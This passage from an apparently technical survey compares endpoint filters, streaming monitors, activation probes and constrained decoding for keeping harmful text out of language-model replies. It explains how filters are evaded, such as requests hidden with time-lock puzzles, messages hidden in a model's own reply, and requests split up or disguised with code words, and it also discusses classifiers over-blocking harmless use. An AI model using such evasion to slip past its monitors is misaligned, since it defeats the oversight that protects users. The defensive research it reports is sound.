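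With a limit of N draws, the share of requests that end in harmful output is 0.3125 × (1 − 0.856ᴺ). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general version of this formula for systems that generate several answers and submit one that a checker accepts. The paper is about correct and incorrect answers, but the mathematics is the same for harmless and harmful ones.

| Maximum draws | Harmful output released | Harmless output released | Refused |
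|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.9% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18.4% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 37.2% | 46.0% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 54.2% | 21.1% |
| No limit | 31.25% | 68.75% | 0% |

Every row has 2.2 harmless outputs for each harmful one. Redrawing releases more outputs of both kinds without making a released output more likely to be harmful. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made a related point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts cannot reduce the chance that the tests accept a wrong program, so accuracy cannot rise above a fixed ceiling. Because wrong programs also do damage, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

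The 31% figure assumes that each new draw has the same 90% chance of being harmful. If instead 90% of requests always lead to harmful output and the other 10% never do, the average is unchanged, and refusing on the first flag still releases harmful output for 4.5% of requests. But with unlimited redrawing, every request in the harmful group eventually produces a harmful output that the filter misses, so harmful output is released for 90% of requests.

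Iyengar found this kind of unevenness in mathematics. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A flag is therefore evidence about the request as well as the output. Suppose one request in a hundred is like the one in the table, and the rest lead to harmful output 0.1% of the time. After one flag, the probability that the request is dangerous rises from 1% to 44%, and after two in a row it is 98%. A developer with these numbers might allow one redraw, in case the first flag was a false alarm on a harmless request, and refuse if the second output is also flagged.

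Adding more filters helps less than it might seem to, because different filters can miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on the mathematics benchmark but not on a science benchmark.

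### Harms that an efficient filter cannot recognise

Better training might reduce a filter's error rate, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no efficient filter works. Their main results assume the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't help.

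In the version that the paper uses, the maker multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, picks a number r, and publishes n and r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

that is, the remainder on dividing by n after squaring r a total of t times. Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 becomes 4, and the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Without the shortcut, a solver has to square ten times. Nobody has proved that solvers of large puzzles have no other shortcut, but cryptographers have not found one in decades of work.

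To get a harmful request past a prompt filter, an attacker encrypts it, using the solution to a slow-to-solve puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, using these bits in place of the random ones the model needs to choose its tokens. The model that Ball and colleagues construct can work backwards from the prompt to the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it.

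They prove that such an attacker and model exist for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If the model can perform about t steps of computation, no filter limited to fewer than about tᵋ steps, for some ε between 0 and 1, can reliably tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. A filter with as much time as the model could also solve the puzzle. But if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter (the usual formal meaning of "efficient") can detect the hidden request. This second result needs a weaker assumption than time-lock puzzles.

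It is realistic to assume that a filter has less computing power than the model it checks. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that filters have to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model may reason at length. But if anything, the theorem about prompts supports filtering the output, because once the constructed model has decrypted the request, it answers in plain text, which an output filter can read.

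**Output filters.** Ball and colleagues also construct a model that defeats output filters by hiding a harmful message in its own reply, using the same method. They prove that no efficient filter can distinguish its replies from those of an ordinary model, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The relevant gap is between the filter and the theorem's measure of harm, which solves the puzzle and rates the hidden message. Neither the filter nor the model can consult this measure. In practice, a user might solve the puzzle, using weeks of computing time to extract a weapon design from an ordinary-looking letter. The puzzle would have to be easier for that to be feasible, and the theorem would then cover only filters with correspondingly less time.

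Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem does not rule out a filter that looks for a card number, for example. It applies to harms that become clear only later or after much more work. Their informal example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

They also call their constructed models' behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". The theorems prove that such models exist, not that any company has built one or that ordinary training would produce one. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes further than the proofs when it concludes that systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe". *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a similar objection to related results, that the training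 process "is not a cryptographer", but suggests that safety training itself might teach a model to hide things. Ball and colleagues reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments that tested two small guard models on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. The researchers then gave the prompts to language models that others had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts, and then between 59% and 67% of the replies to them. The reply figures include harmless replies, so they are not miss rates. When the researchers encoded the prompts by shifting each letter along the alphabet, Llama Guard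 let through 88%. This is evidence that hiding a request behind a little computation works against a weak prompt filter, but the cipher test covered only prompts, so it does not support the output theorem.

### Whether the same limits apply to monitors

The output theorem also applies to a streaming monitor that reads only the reply's tokens. If such a monitor could detect the hidden messages, an endpoint filter could detect them too by running the monitor on every prefix of the finished reply. This takes T runs for a reply of T tokens, which is still efficient, so the filter would contradict the theorem.

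The two theorems may not apply to a monitor with access to the model's reasoning. The constructed model has to decrypt a hidden request before answering it. If it does this in written reasoning, the request appears there in plain text, and the monitor can read it without solving the puzzle. If the model decrypts the request in its internal activations instead, the monitor needs access to those and a way to interpret them. Ball and colleagues also conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals.

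Operator control over sampling would also block the construction for outputs, because the model can hide a message in the random bits only if it chooses them. If the operator's software picks each token with independent random bits, the model can control the text only by giving one token nearly all the probability at each step. A monitor that reads the probabilities might detect this, although a model could still hide a message in some other way.

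Path constraints change the reply as the model writes it, which might damage a hidden message. The closest theorem in the paper is about filters that rewrite prompts. It shows that if a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in a text) survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives them too. It does not cover rules that restrict the next token of a reply.

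## The case for judging text while it is being written

An endpoint filter protects the reader of a chat reply only if the service holds the reply back until the filter has run. If a model writes 40 tokens a second, the reader would wait four seconds for a 160-token reply and forty seconds for one ten times as long. If the service instead shows each token as the model writes it, the reader may see harmful text before the filter runs. A streaming monitor can check the reply piece by piece before release, but it has to judge unfinished text, and one false alarm cuts off a reply that might have been harmless.

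### Checking before releasing

The simplest case is a search for fixed patterns of characters. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, builds a monitor that checks each chunk of text for these patterns before releasing it. Each rule consists of two patterns, and a reply breaks the rule once both have appeared. A pattern can start in one chunk and end several chunks later, so the monitor stores how far each partial match has got. Frost proves that the monitor withholds exactly the chunk that a fresh scan of the whole text would withhold, however the text is divided, and finds no mismatch in 101,653 test cases. The monitor is also faster on long replies, taking 30 milliseconds in total for 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, compared with 97 milliseconds for rescanning.

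Even here, unfinished text can cause false matches. Suppose a pattern matches only the whole word "cat", and the text so far ends in "cat". The next letter could turn the word into "cats", which doesn't match. Frost's monitor treats the end of the text so far as the end of the word, so it can withhold a chunk that one more letter would have cleared.

Frost claims only that the monitor applies the written rules exactly. A paraphrase gets past the monitor, so services that need to check meaning use trained classifiers, which usually need much more context than one extra letter.

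### Every token, every sentence or once

More frequent checks can add delay, but Yu and colleagues show that most of it is avoidable. The average reply in their simulation has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each call to their sentence-level monitor, SentGuard, takes 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end therefore adds 36 milliseconds, while pausing the model to check every chunk adds 576 (16 × 36). Their buffer lets SentGuard work while the model writes, which brings the added time back to 36 milliseconds for models that write up to 160 tokens a second. At that speed a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes chunks faster than SentGuard can check them, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

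How soon the first words appear matters more to the reader than how long the whole reply takes. At 40 tokens a second, the first checked chunk would appear after about 0.3 seconds, compared with just over four seconds if the service waited for the whole reply.

Checking every token can also be fast enough. The guard models timed in *Predict, Don't React* took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than Llama 3 8B, a small language model, takes to write a token. The main argument for waiting until the end of a sentence is therefore accuracy.

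On five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences. It also flagged an average of 7.41% of harmless replies at some point, with rates from about 4% to 15% on individual sets. A service that cut off that many harmless replies would annoy its users, but the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower because these sets contain many replies on sensitive subjects.

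Guard models built for complete replies did far worse on partial ones. On a test set that includes the model's written reasoning, the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 45% of harmless replies, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59%. A developer can't expect a filter designed for finished replies to be similarly accurate when it is run repeatedly during writing.

Stopping early also saves some computation. SentGuard halted unsafe replies after 5% to 27% of their tokens, depending on the test set. But if only one reply in a thousand is unsafe, stopping early reduces the total text the model generates by less than 0.1%.

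### Unsafe already, or likely to become so

To train a monitor on unfinished text, developers need to decide which unfinished texts count as unsafe. Most safety datasets label only the complete reply. Copying that label to every prefix of a harmful reply would train the monitor to treat harmless opening words, such as "The", as unsafe.

One solution is to look for the point where the text becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor that classifies every token, found this point in replies already labelled unsafe. They cut each reply off after every token and had several language models continue it. The whole-response version of Qwen3Guard then judged the completed texts. If it judged at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, another model judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what would follow.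 This second test was necessary because a model may continue an innocent opening harmfully. The first token to pass both tests and all later ones were labelled unsafe, and the earlier ones were counted as safe. The procedure estimates where the shortest bad prefix ends from a sample of continuations, whereas the formal definition requires all of them.

*Predict, Don't React* instead trains its monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. Let x be the prompt, y₁…yₜ the reply so far, and ỹ a possible continuation. The target is

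V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[O(x, y₁…yₜỹ)], with ỹ drawn from q(· | x, y₁…yₜ)

Here O is a safety judge's score for the completed reply, from 0 to 1, and q is a distribution over continuations. V is therefore the average harm score of the replies that might result. Computing it exactly would mean going through every possible continuation, so the researchers sample M of them and take the mean:

v̂ₜ = (1/M) · Σ O(x, y₁…yₜỹₘ), summed over m = 1, …, M

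Four language models each generated four continuations, so M was 16. Qwen3Guard was the judge. At the last token of a training reply, nothing is left to forecast, so the label is the known verdict on the whole reply.

The paper's example of the difference is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". If 14 of its 16 continuations get a harm score of 1 and the other two get 0, StreamGuard's target is 0.875. The prefix also passes the first Qwen3Guard test, at 87.5%, but it should fail the second because it doesn't yet contain any instructions. A monitor trained on the boundary would let the model continue, while one trained on the forecast would probably stop it.

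Stopping the reply there would also block the harmless continuations. *FreoStream* (2026) distinguishes this error from ordinary over-refusal, because the model would have given a safe, useful answer if the monitor had not blocked it.

The forecast depends on q, the models that supply the continuations. If the monitored model steers away from harm better than those models do, StreamGuard will overestimate the risk.

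### How early the flags come

*Predict, Don't React* compares the two approaches on 813 unsafe replies, each with its first unsafe sentence marked. A flag is on time if it comes no later than the end of that sentence. A monitor that flagged everything at the first token would get a perfect score on these replies, so the last column gives false alarms on a separate set of harmless replies that share many words with dangerous ones. Both monitors have eight billion parameters.

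| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard caught about 22 more replies on time without more false alarms. But in 91% of the examples, the marked sentence is the first one, so those examples test whether a monitor can recognise an answer that is harmful from the start, often with a strong clue in the prompt. Only about 73 replies test whether it can follow a text that begins harmlessly and turns harmful later.

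A flag at the end of the sentence also counts as on time, but a service that shows each token immediately would already have shown the reader that sentence. With a one-sentence buffer, the flag would come before the reader saw any of the sentence.

How the researchers combined the 16 scores affected the results more than which of the two monitors they used. When they trained StreamGuard on the highest score instead of the mean, it flagged 95.1% of unsafe replies on time, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the lowest score, it flagged only 82.5% on time, and false alarms fell to 4.1%. StreamGuard was also on time for more replies when Llama 3 8B supplied all the continuations (93.8%) than when a similar-sized Qwen model did (85.9%).

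### What partial text costs in accuracy

Comparing the two versions of Qwen3Guard gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a monitor loses by judging text as it appears. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe replies that get flagged). On six test sets, the whole-response version has an average F1 of 83.6 out of 100 and the streaming version 80.4, when both have eight billion parameters and treat controversial content as unsafe. StreamGuard reaches 81.9, closing nearly half the gap.

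The loss varies from 0.7 points on one test set to 5.9 on another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts it at about two points across its own, broader tests, and attributes it both to the partial context and to a simpler classifier that has to be fast. Some of the loss would therefore probably remain even if both versions waited until the text was complete.

*From Judgment to Interference* found little or no loss with a monitor trained for partial text. The researchers built a dataset, FineHarm, of about 29,000 prompts with replies, of which 12,837 are harmful. To label individual tokens, they had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. This rule is crude, because it labels even an ordinary noun as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence, but they judged it more reliable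 than asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

Their Streaming Content Monitor learns from these labels and from a label for the whole reply. During training, one part of the network scores tokens and another classifies the whole reply. Training penalizes disagreement between the two, so a reply classified as harmful should contain at least one flagged token. Only the token scorer runs in deployment.

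The monitor stops a reply at the kth flagged token, a rule the paper calls delay-k. As k increases from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 84% to 98%, and recall falls from about 99% to 91%. A small k might suit a children's service, while a larger one might suit a customer service chatbot.

With the value of k that worked best in validation, the monitor's average F1 for harmful and harmless replies was above 0.95 out of 1, and it stopped harmful replies after an average of 18% of their tokens. It has to read a harmless reply to the end before clearing it.

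A seven-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete replies wrongly flagged 37% of harmless replies when run on partial ones. A Streaming Content Monitor of the same size wrongly flagged 2.3%. But both were trained and tested on replies from FineHarm, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Isolated errors add up over a long reply under delay-k, but they matter less under the rule that Qwen3Guard-Stream uses, which flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row. Suppose each token of a harmless reply had an independent 0.2% chance of a false flag. In a 500-token reply, the chance of at least one false flag would be 63%. A delay-3 rule would cut the chance of a false alarm to 8%, and the two-in-a-row rule would cut it to about 0.2%. In a 2,000-token reply, the chance would be 76% with the delay-3 rule and less than 1% with the two-in-a-row rule. Real errors come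 in clusters, which makes consecutive false flags more common than this. Still, a developer who sets k on short replies should test it again on long ones.

### Judging the reply together with the request

The best-documented streaming monitors in commercial use are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution" of written rules about what is allowed. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more compute.

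That version had one classifier for the prompt and another that read the reply as the model wrote it, without access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around these classifiers. An attacker could spread a forbidden request over harmless-looking parts of a long prompt, or get the model to answer in substitute terms that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. In tests on difficult science questions, one reduced its accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

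The replacement is an *exchange classifier*. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context each time. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together, and a code word is easier to spot next to the prompt that defines it.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the old system, the exchange classifier and two later versions. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

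| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Computing cost relative to old system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (old) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

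The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but it is based on two successful attacks. At the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, with roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is firmer evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. The comparison still isn't clean, because the exchange classifier used a larger model to read replies than the old system did, the two systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic later changed some of the questions and the rewards.

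The new system's main change was to let the classifier read each reply alongside its prompt. The old system already checked replies as they appeared, so the improvement is also not evidence for streaming itself. An endpoint filter that reads both the prompt and the reply would have the same advantage, and many guard models already read both. Streaming let Anthropic add this context without making users wait for the full reply.

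### Two stages and a probe

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because only the larger one can trigger a refusal.

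The first stage of the final system is an *activation probe*. While a language model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

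Scores for single tokens jump around, and one high value could stop a harmless reply. The probe therefore learns from an average over the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) · Σ (w·ψₜ₋ₖ + b), summed over k = 0, …, M − 1

Here ψ is the activations at a token, and w and b are the learned weights and offset. The best smoothing window was about 16 tokens, and more attacks got through with less smoothing or with much more smoothing. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number between steps.

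Anthropic had labels only for complete exchanges, so a harmless opening to a harmful reply had no label of its own. If two replies begin with the same paragraph and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where τ is a constant, so that positions with high harm scores count most. The probe can then score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply is penalized heavily.

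If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they let through fewer attacks than either did alone on a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations led to a refusal flag. The published refusal rate for the first Constitutional Classifiers was 0.38%, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower than the rebuilt version's.

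Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a *universal jailbreak*, which here means a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the bounty programme had also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

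### Limits of probes

A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company that rents a model it cannot inspect has to use a text monitor such as StreamGuard.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied probes that check prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks, and left probes on replies to future work.

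They also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Averaging the scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens. One of their better designs instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which resembles Anthropic's smoothing. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. In tests, using a probe and sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores to a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone.

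Software for running models can delay a probe's effect. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for using probes during live generation. A probe can run *inline*, where generation waits for its result and it can stop the reply, or in the background, where it can only record. On vLLM, a common program for serving language models to many users, even an inline probe stops the reply at least one token late, because vLLM plans each step for a whole batch of requests before it checks for cancelled ones. Waiting for a slow probe would also delay every other request in the batch. A service that holds back even one sentence before showing it to the user can discard the extra token.

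### After the flag

Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, hands requests flagged by a classifier to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refusing them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch, and describes the filters for cybersecurity and biology as "quite sensitive". Switches could therefore occur in up to 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many queries. But at that rate, a session of 20 queries would have only a 1% chance of a flag, so the newer filters may well trigger more often. They also cover cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests can look almost the same.

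Switching to another model makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user, so a developer can set a stricter threshold. The developer can also resample the flagged passage, but this changes which text the model can produce and so amounts to a path constraint.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic expects them to keep blocking some harmless uses. Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it works to make the classifiers more accurate.

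## The case for restricting which text can be sampled

A streaming monitor can miss a forbidden passage, and when it catches one, the reply is cut off partway. For a rule that software can check exactly, a path constraint avoids both problems, because the model cannot write the forbidden text and has to continue some other way. Jailbreaks do not weaken this guarantee, because the software sets a forbidden token's probability to zero even if a clever prompt has raised it from one in a million to 99%.

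A constraint that blocks a card number in digits does not block the same number spelled out in words. Constraints also change how likely the remaining texts are, sometimes by a lot, and correcting this takes extra computation.

### One step at a time

The standard method, which developers also use for JSON output, is *locally constrained decoding*. At each step, software checks, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the reply could still satisfy the rule if that token came next. It sets the probabilities of the tokens that fail to zero and divides the others by their total so that they add up to one again. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, define the new distribution in a form equivalent to this:

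q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · 1[x₁…xₜ can still be completed] / L

The bracketed term is 1 if some valid completion exists and 0 otherwise, and L is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The software removes exactly the tokens that would create what runtime verification calls a bad prefix.

Suppose a letter so far ends in the first twelve digits of the customer's card number. The model gives the thirteenth digit a probability of 97%, a full stop 2% and a dash 1%. If that digit is blocked, L is 0.03, so the probability of the full stop rises to two thirds and that of the dash to one third. The letter must therefore continue in a way that the model originally gave only a 3% chance.

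The usual check accepts a token if any valid completion exists, however long. A model writing JSON could therefore keep opening braces until it reached the length limit with none of them closed. Dang and colleagues gave a model 128 tokens to write a request to another program in JSON, and about 5% of the outputs produced under the usual check broke the format. Their method works backwards from the length limit to find which tokens leave room for a valid ending, and every output it produced followed the format. Generation took 10% longer than with no constraint, compared with 8% longer for the usual check.

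### Rules that software can enforce

Many constraints are finite automata, like the monitors in runtime verification. For the card number, the automaton's state records how many digits the text has just matched in order. Once the count reaches twelve, the constraint prevents the model from sampling the next digit of the card number.

A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth. Developers instead use context-free grammars, which define valid text through rules that can refer to themselves. For example, a grammar might define an expression as either a number or two expressions joined by a plus sign.

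A program can follow the grammar of its language and still crash. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to conditions on what a program does when it runs. In one example, an unfinished C program allocates memory and then stores 16 divided by `num` there. If the allocation fails or `num` is zero, this causes an error that no later line can repair. AGDecode therefore allows the division only if the earlier code has ruled out zero.

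To check a token, AGDecode translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, with placeholders for the unwritten parts. A solver, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to determine whether some completion avoids the forbidden errors on every path through the code. Maghera and colleagues prove that this method blocks exactly the right tokens if the solver always reaches an answer. Real solvers sometimes run out of time. When that happens, a developer can reject the token, which keeps the guarantee but may block good code. The developer can also accept the token for now and rely on a later check, which covers the whole program so far.

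Maghera and colleagues tested the second option on 77 programming tasks with CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, and gave the solver five seconds per check. Between 22% and 25% of checks timed out. Rejections took a median of one or two milliseconds, but successful checks typically took one to two seconds. That is far too slow to run at every token, so they suggest checking at the end of each statement.

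The researchers give examples of AGDecode's effectiveness but no overall success rate. In one example, the model had written a line that checks a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) before the program uses it. When the researchers deleted that line, AGDecode blocked the token that used the pointer. But some programs reached dead ends. In C, an asterisk before a pointer's name accesses the memory at that address. If the model had already written the asterisk when the solver rejected the name, only another pointer known to be safe could follow, because the prototype could not go back and delete the asterisk.

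### How a constraint changes the odds

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The output ends safely with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. So 5% of all outputs start with A and end safely, and 45% start with B and end safely. Rejection sampling keeps only these outputs, so 5 of every 50 outputs it returns, or 10%, start with A.

Locally constrained decoding allows both A and B as the first token, because each can still lead to a safe ending. The model therefore picks A half the time. At the second step, the software removes the unsafe endings and rescales the rest, which multiplies the probabilities of the safe endings after A by ten. Every output is safe, but 50% of them start with A instead of 10%. The method favours openings after which the model would usually have broken the rule.

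This happens because the software rescales probabilities separately after each opening. When it removes the unsafe endings after A, their probability passes to the safe endings after A, and none goes to B. Drawing more samples does not help. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that, for database test files that an unconstrained model almost never got right, the outputs of locally constrained decoding stayed just as far from the target distribution however many samples they drew.

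A constraint can also steer the model into text that is hard to finish. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model writing about home loans could get as far as "30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. It then can't finish the word "mortgage" and has no natural way to continue.

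### Weighting tokens by the chance of a safe ending

The distortion disappears if the software takes into account how likely each token is to lead to a safe ending. Let c(x₁…xₜ) be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from that prefix, would produce a safe output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token given that the finished output is safe is

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · c(x₁…xₜ) / c(x₁…xₜ₋₁)

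In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives 10% and 90%, the same as rejection sampling.

This works for outputs of any length. To get the probability of a complete output y, multiply the formula over all its steps. Each c in a numerator cancels with the same c in the next denominator, which leaves

p(y) · c(y) / c(empty prefix)

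For a finished output y, c(y) is 1 if y is safe and 0 if it isn't. For the empty prefix, c is the model's overall chance of producing a safe output, which is the Z in the analysis of rejection sampling. A stepwise constraint with these weights produces each safe output y with probability p(y)/Z and never produces an unsafe one. This is exactly the output distribution of an endpoint filter with unlimited redrawing, but the stepwise constraint never has to discard a finished output.

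Locally constrained decoding amounts to replacing c, the probability that a token leads to a safe ending, with 1 wherever it is above zero. This does no harm when c is about the same for all the allowed tokens.

StreamGuard, a streaming monitor, estimates nearly the same quantity. Its forecast of harm is 1 − c if a judge scores each output as either safe or harmful and the continuations come from the monitored model. A monitor uses the estimate to decide whether to stop generation, while a constraint uses it to choose the next token.

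Computing c exactly means adding up the probabilities of all safe continuations, and there are usually far too many. Sun and Meel (2026) note in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that even counting the texts of a given length that satisfy a rule is #P-complete for the automata they study, so a fast exact algorithm is very unlikely. Practical methods therefore approximate the correction.

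### Many drafts at once

*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several drafts, called particles, in parallel. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) repeat three steps. First, they extend each draft by one token with locally constrained decoding. Then they multiply the draft's weight by L, the total probability of the tokens that the rule allowed at that point. Finally, if a few drafts hold most of the weight, they draw a new set from the existing drafts in proportion to their weights, which tends to duplicate high-weight drafts and remove low-weight ones.

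With 100 particles in the two-token example, about 50 start with A and 50 with B. At the second step, L is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The A particles then have a total weight of 5 and the B particles 45, so A's share is 10%, which is correct. A single particle gets no correction, because there are no others to weigh it against. The approximation improves with more particles, but the number needed rises exponentially with the KL divergence between the locally constrained distribution and the correct one.

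The method can also use checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running an unfinished program on a test case. In Loula and colleagues' experiments, these checks improved accuracy the most. When the model had to write a goal in a formal planning language, accuracy was 6% without constraints, 9% with a grammar and 42% with the full method, which simulated a known plan to see whether it achieved the goal. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

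Weighting the drafts to correct their distorted odds helped less. When the model translated questions into database queries, a grammar raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, and adding the weighting raised it to 59.7%. On the planning task, weighting made no significant difference. Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be less severe in formal languages like these than in ordinary prose.

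### Checking fewer tokens

Locally constrained decoding can be slow because it checks every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000, and shortcuts exist only for certain types of rule. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw a token and check only that one. If the rule forbids it, they remove it from the options and draw again. The first token to pass has the same distribution as if they had checked the whole vocabulary. The method typically needs only two or three checks. On a task where outputs had to match complicated text patterns, it reduced the average time per output from 6.9 seconds to 0.13.

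Because this method skips most of the vocabulary, it does not reveal L, which sequential Monte Carlo needs for its weights. Lipkin and colleagues estimate L by continuing to draw until a second token passes. Let ψ be the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first pass, and n the number of failures in both rounds. Their estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Suppose a forbidden token has probability 0.9 and an allowed token has probability 0.1. The estimate is 0.05 in 90% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 1 in 1%. Single estimates are usually wrong, but their average is exactly 0.1, the true value of L, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to work.

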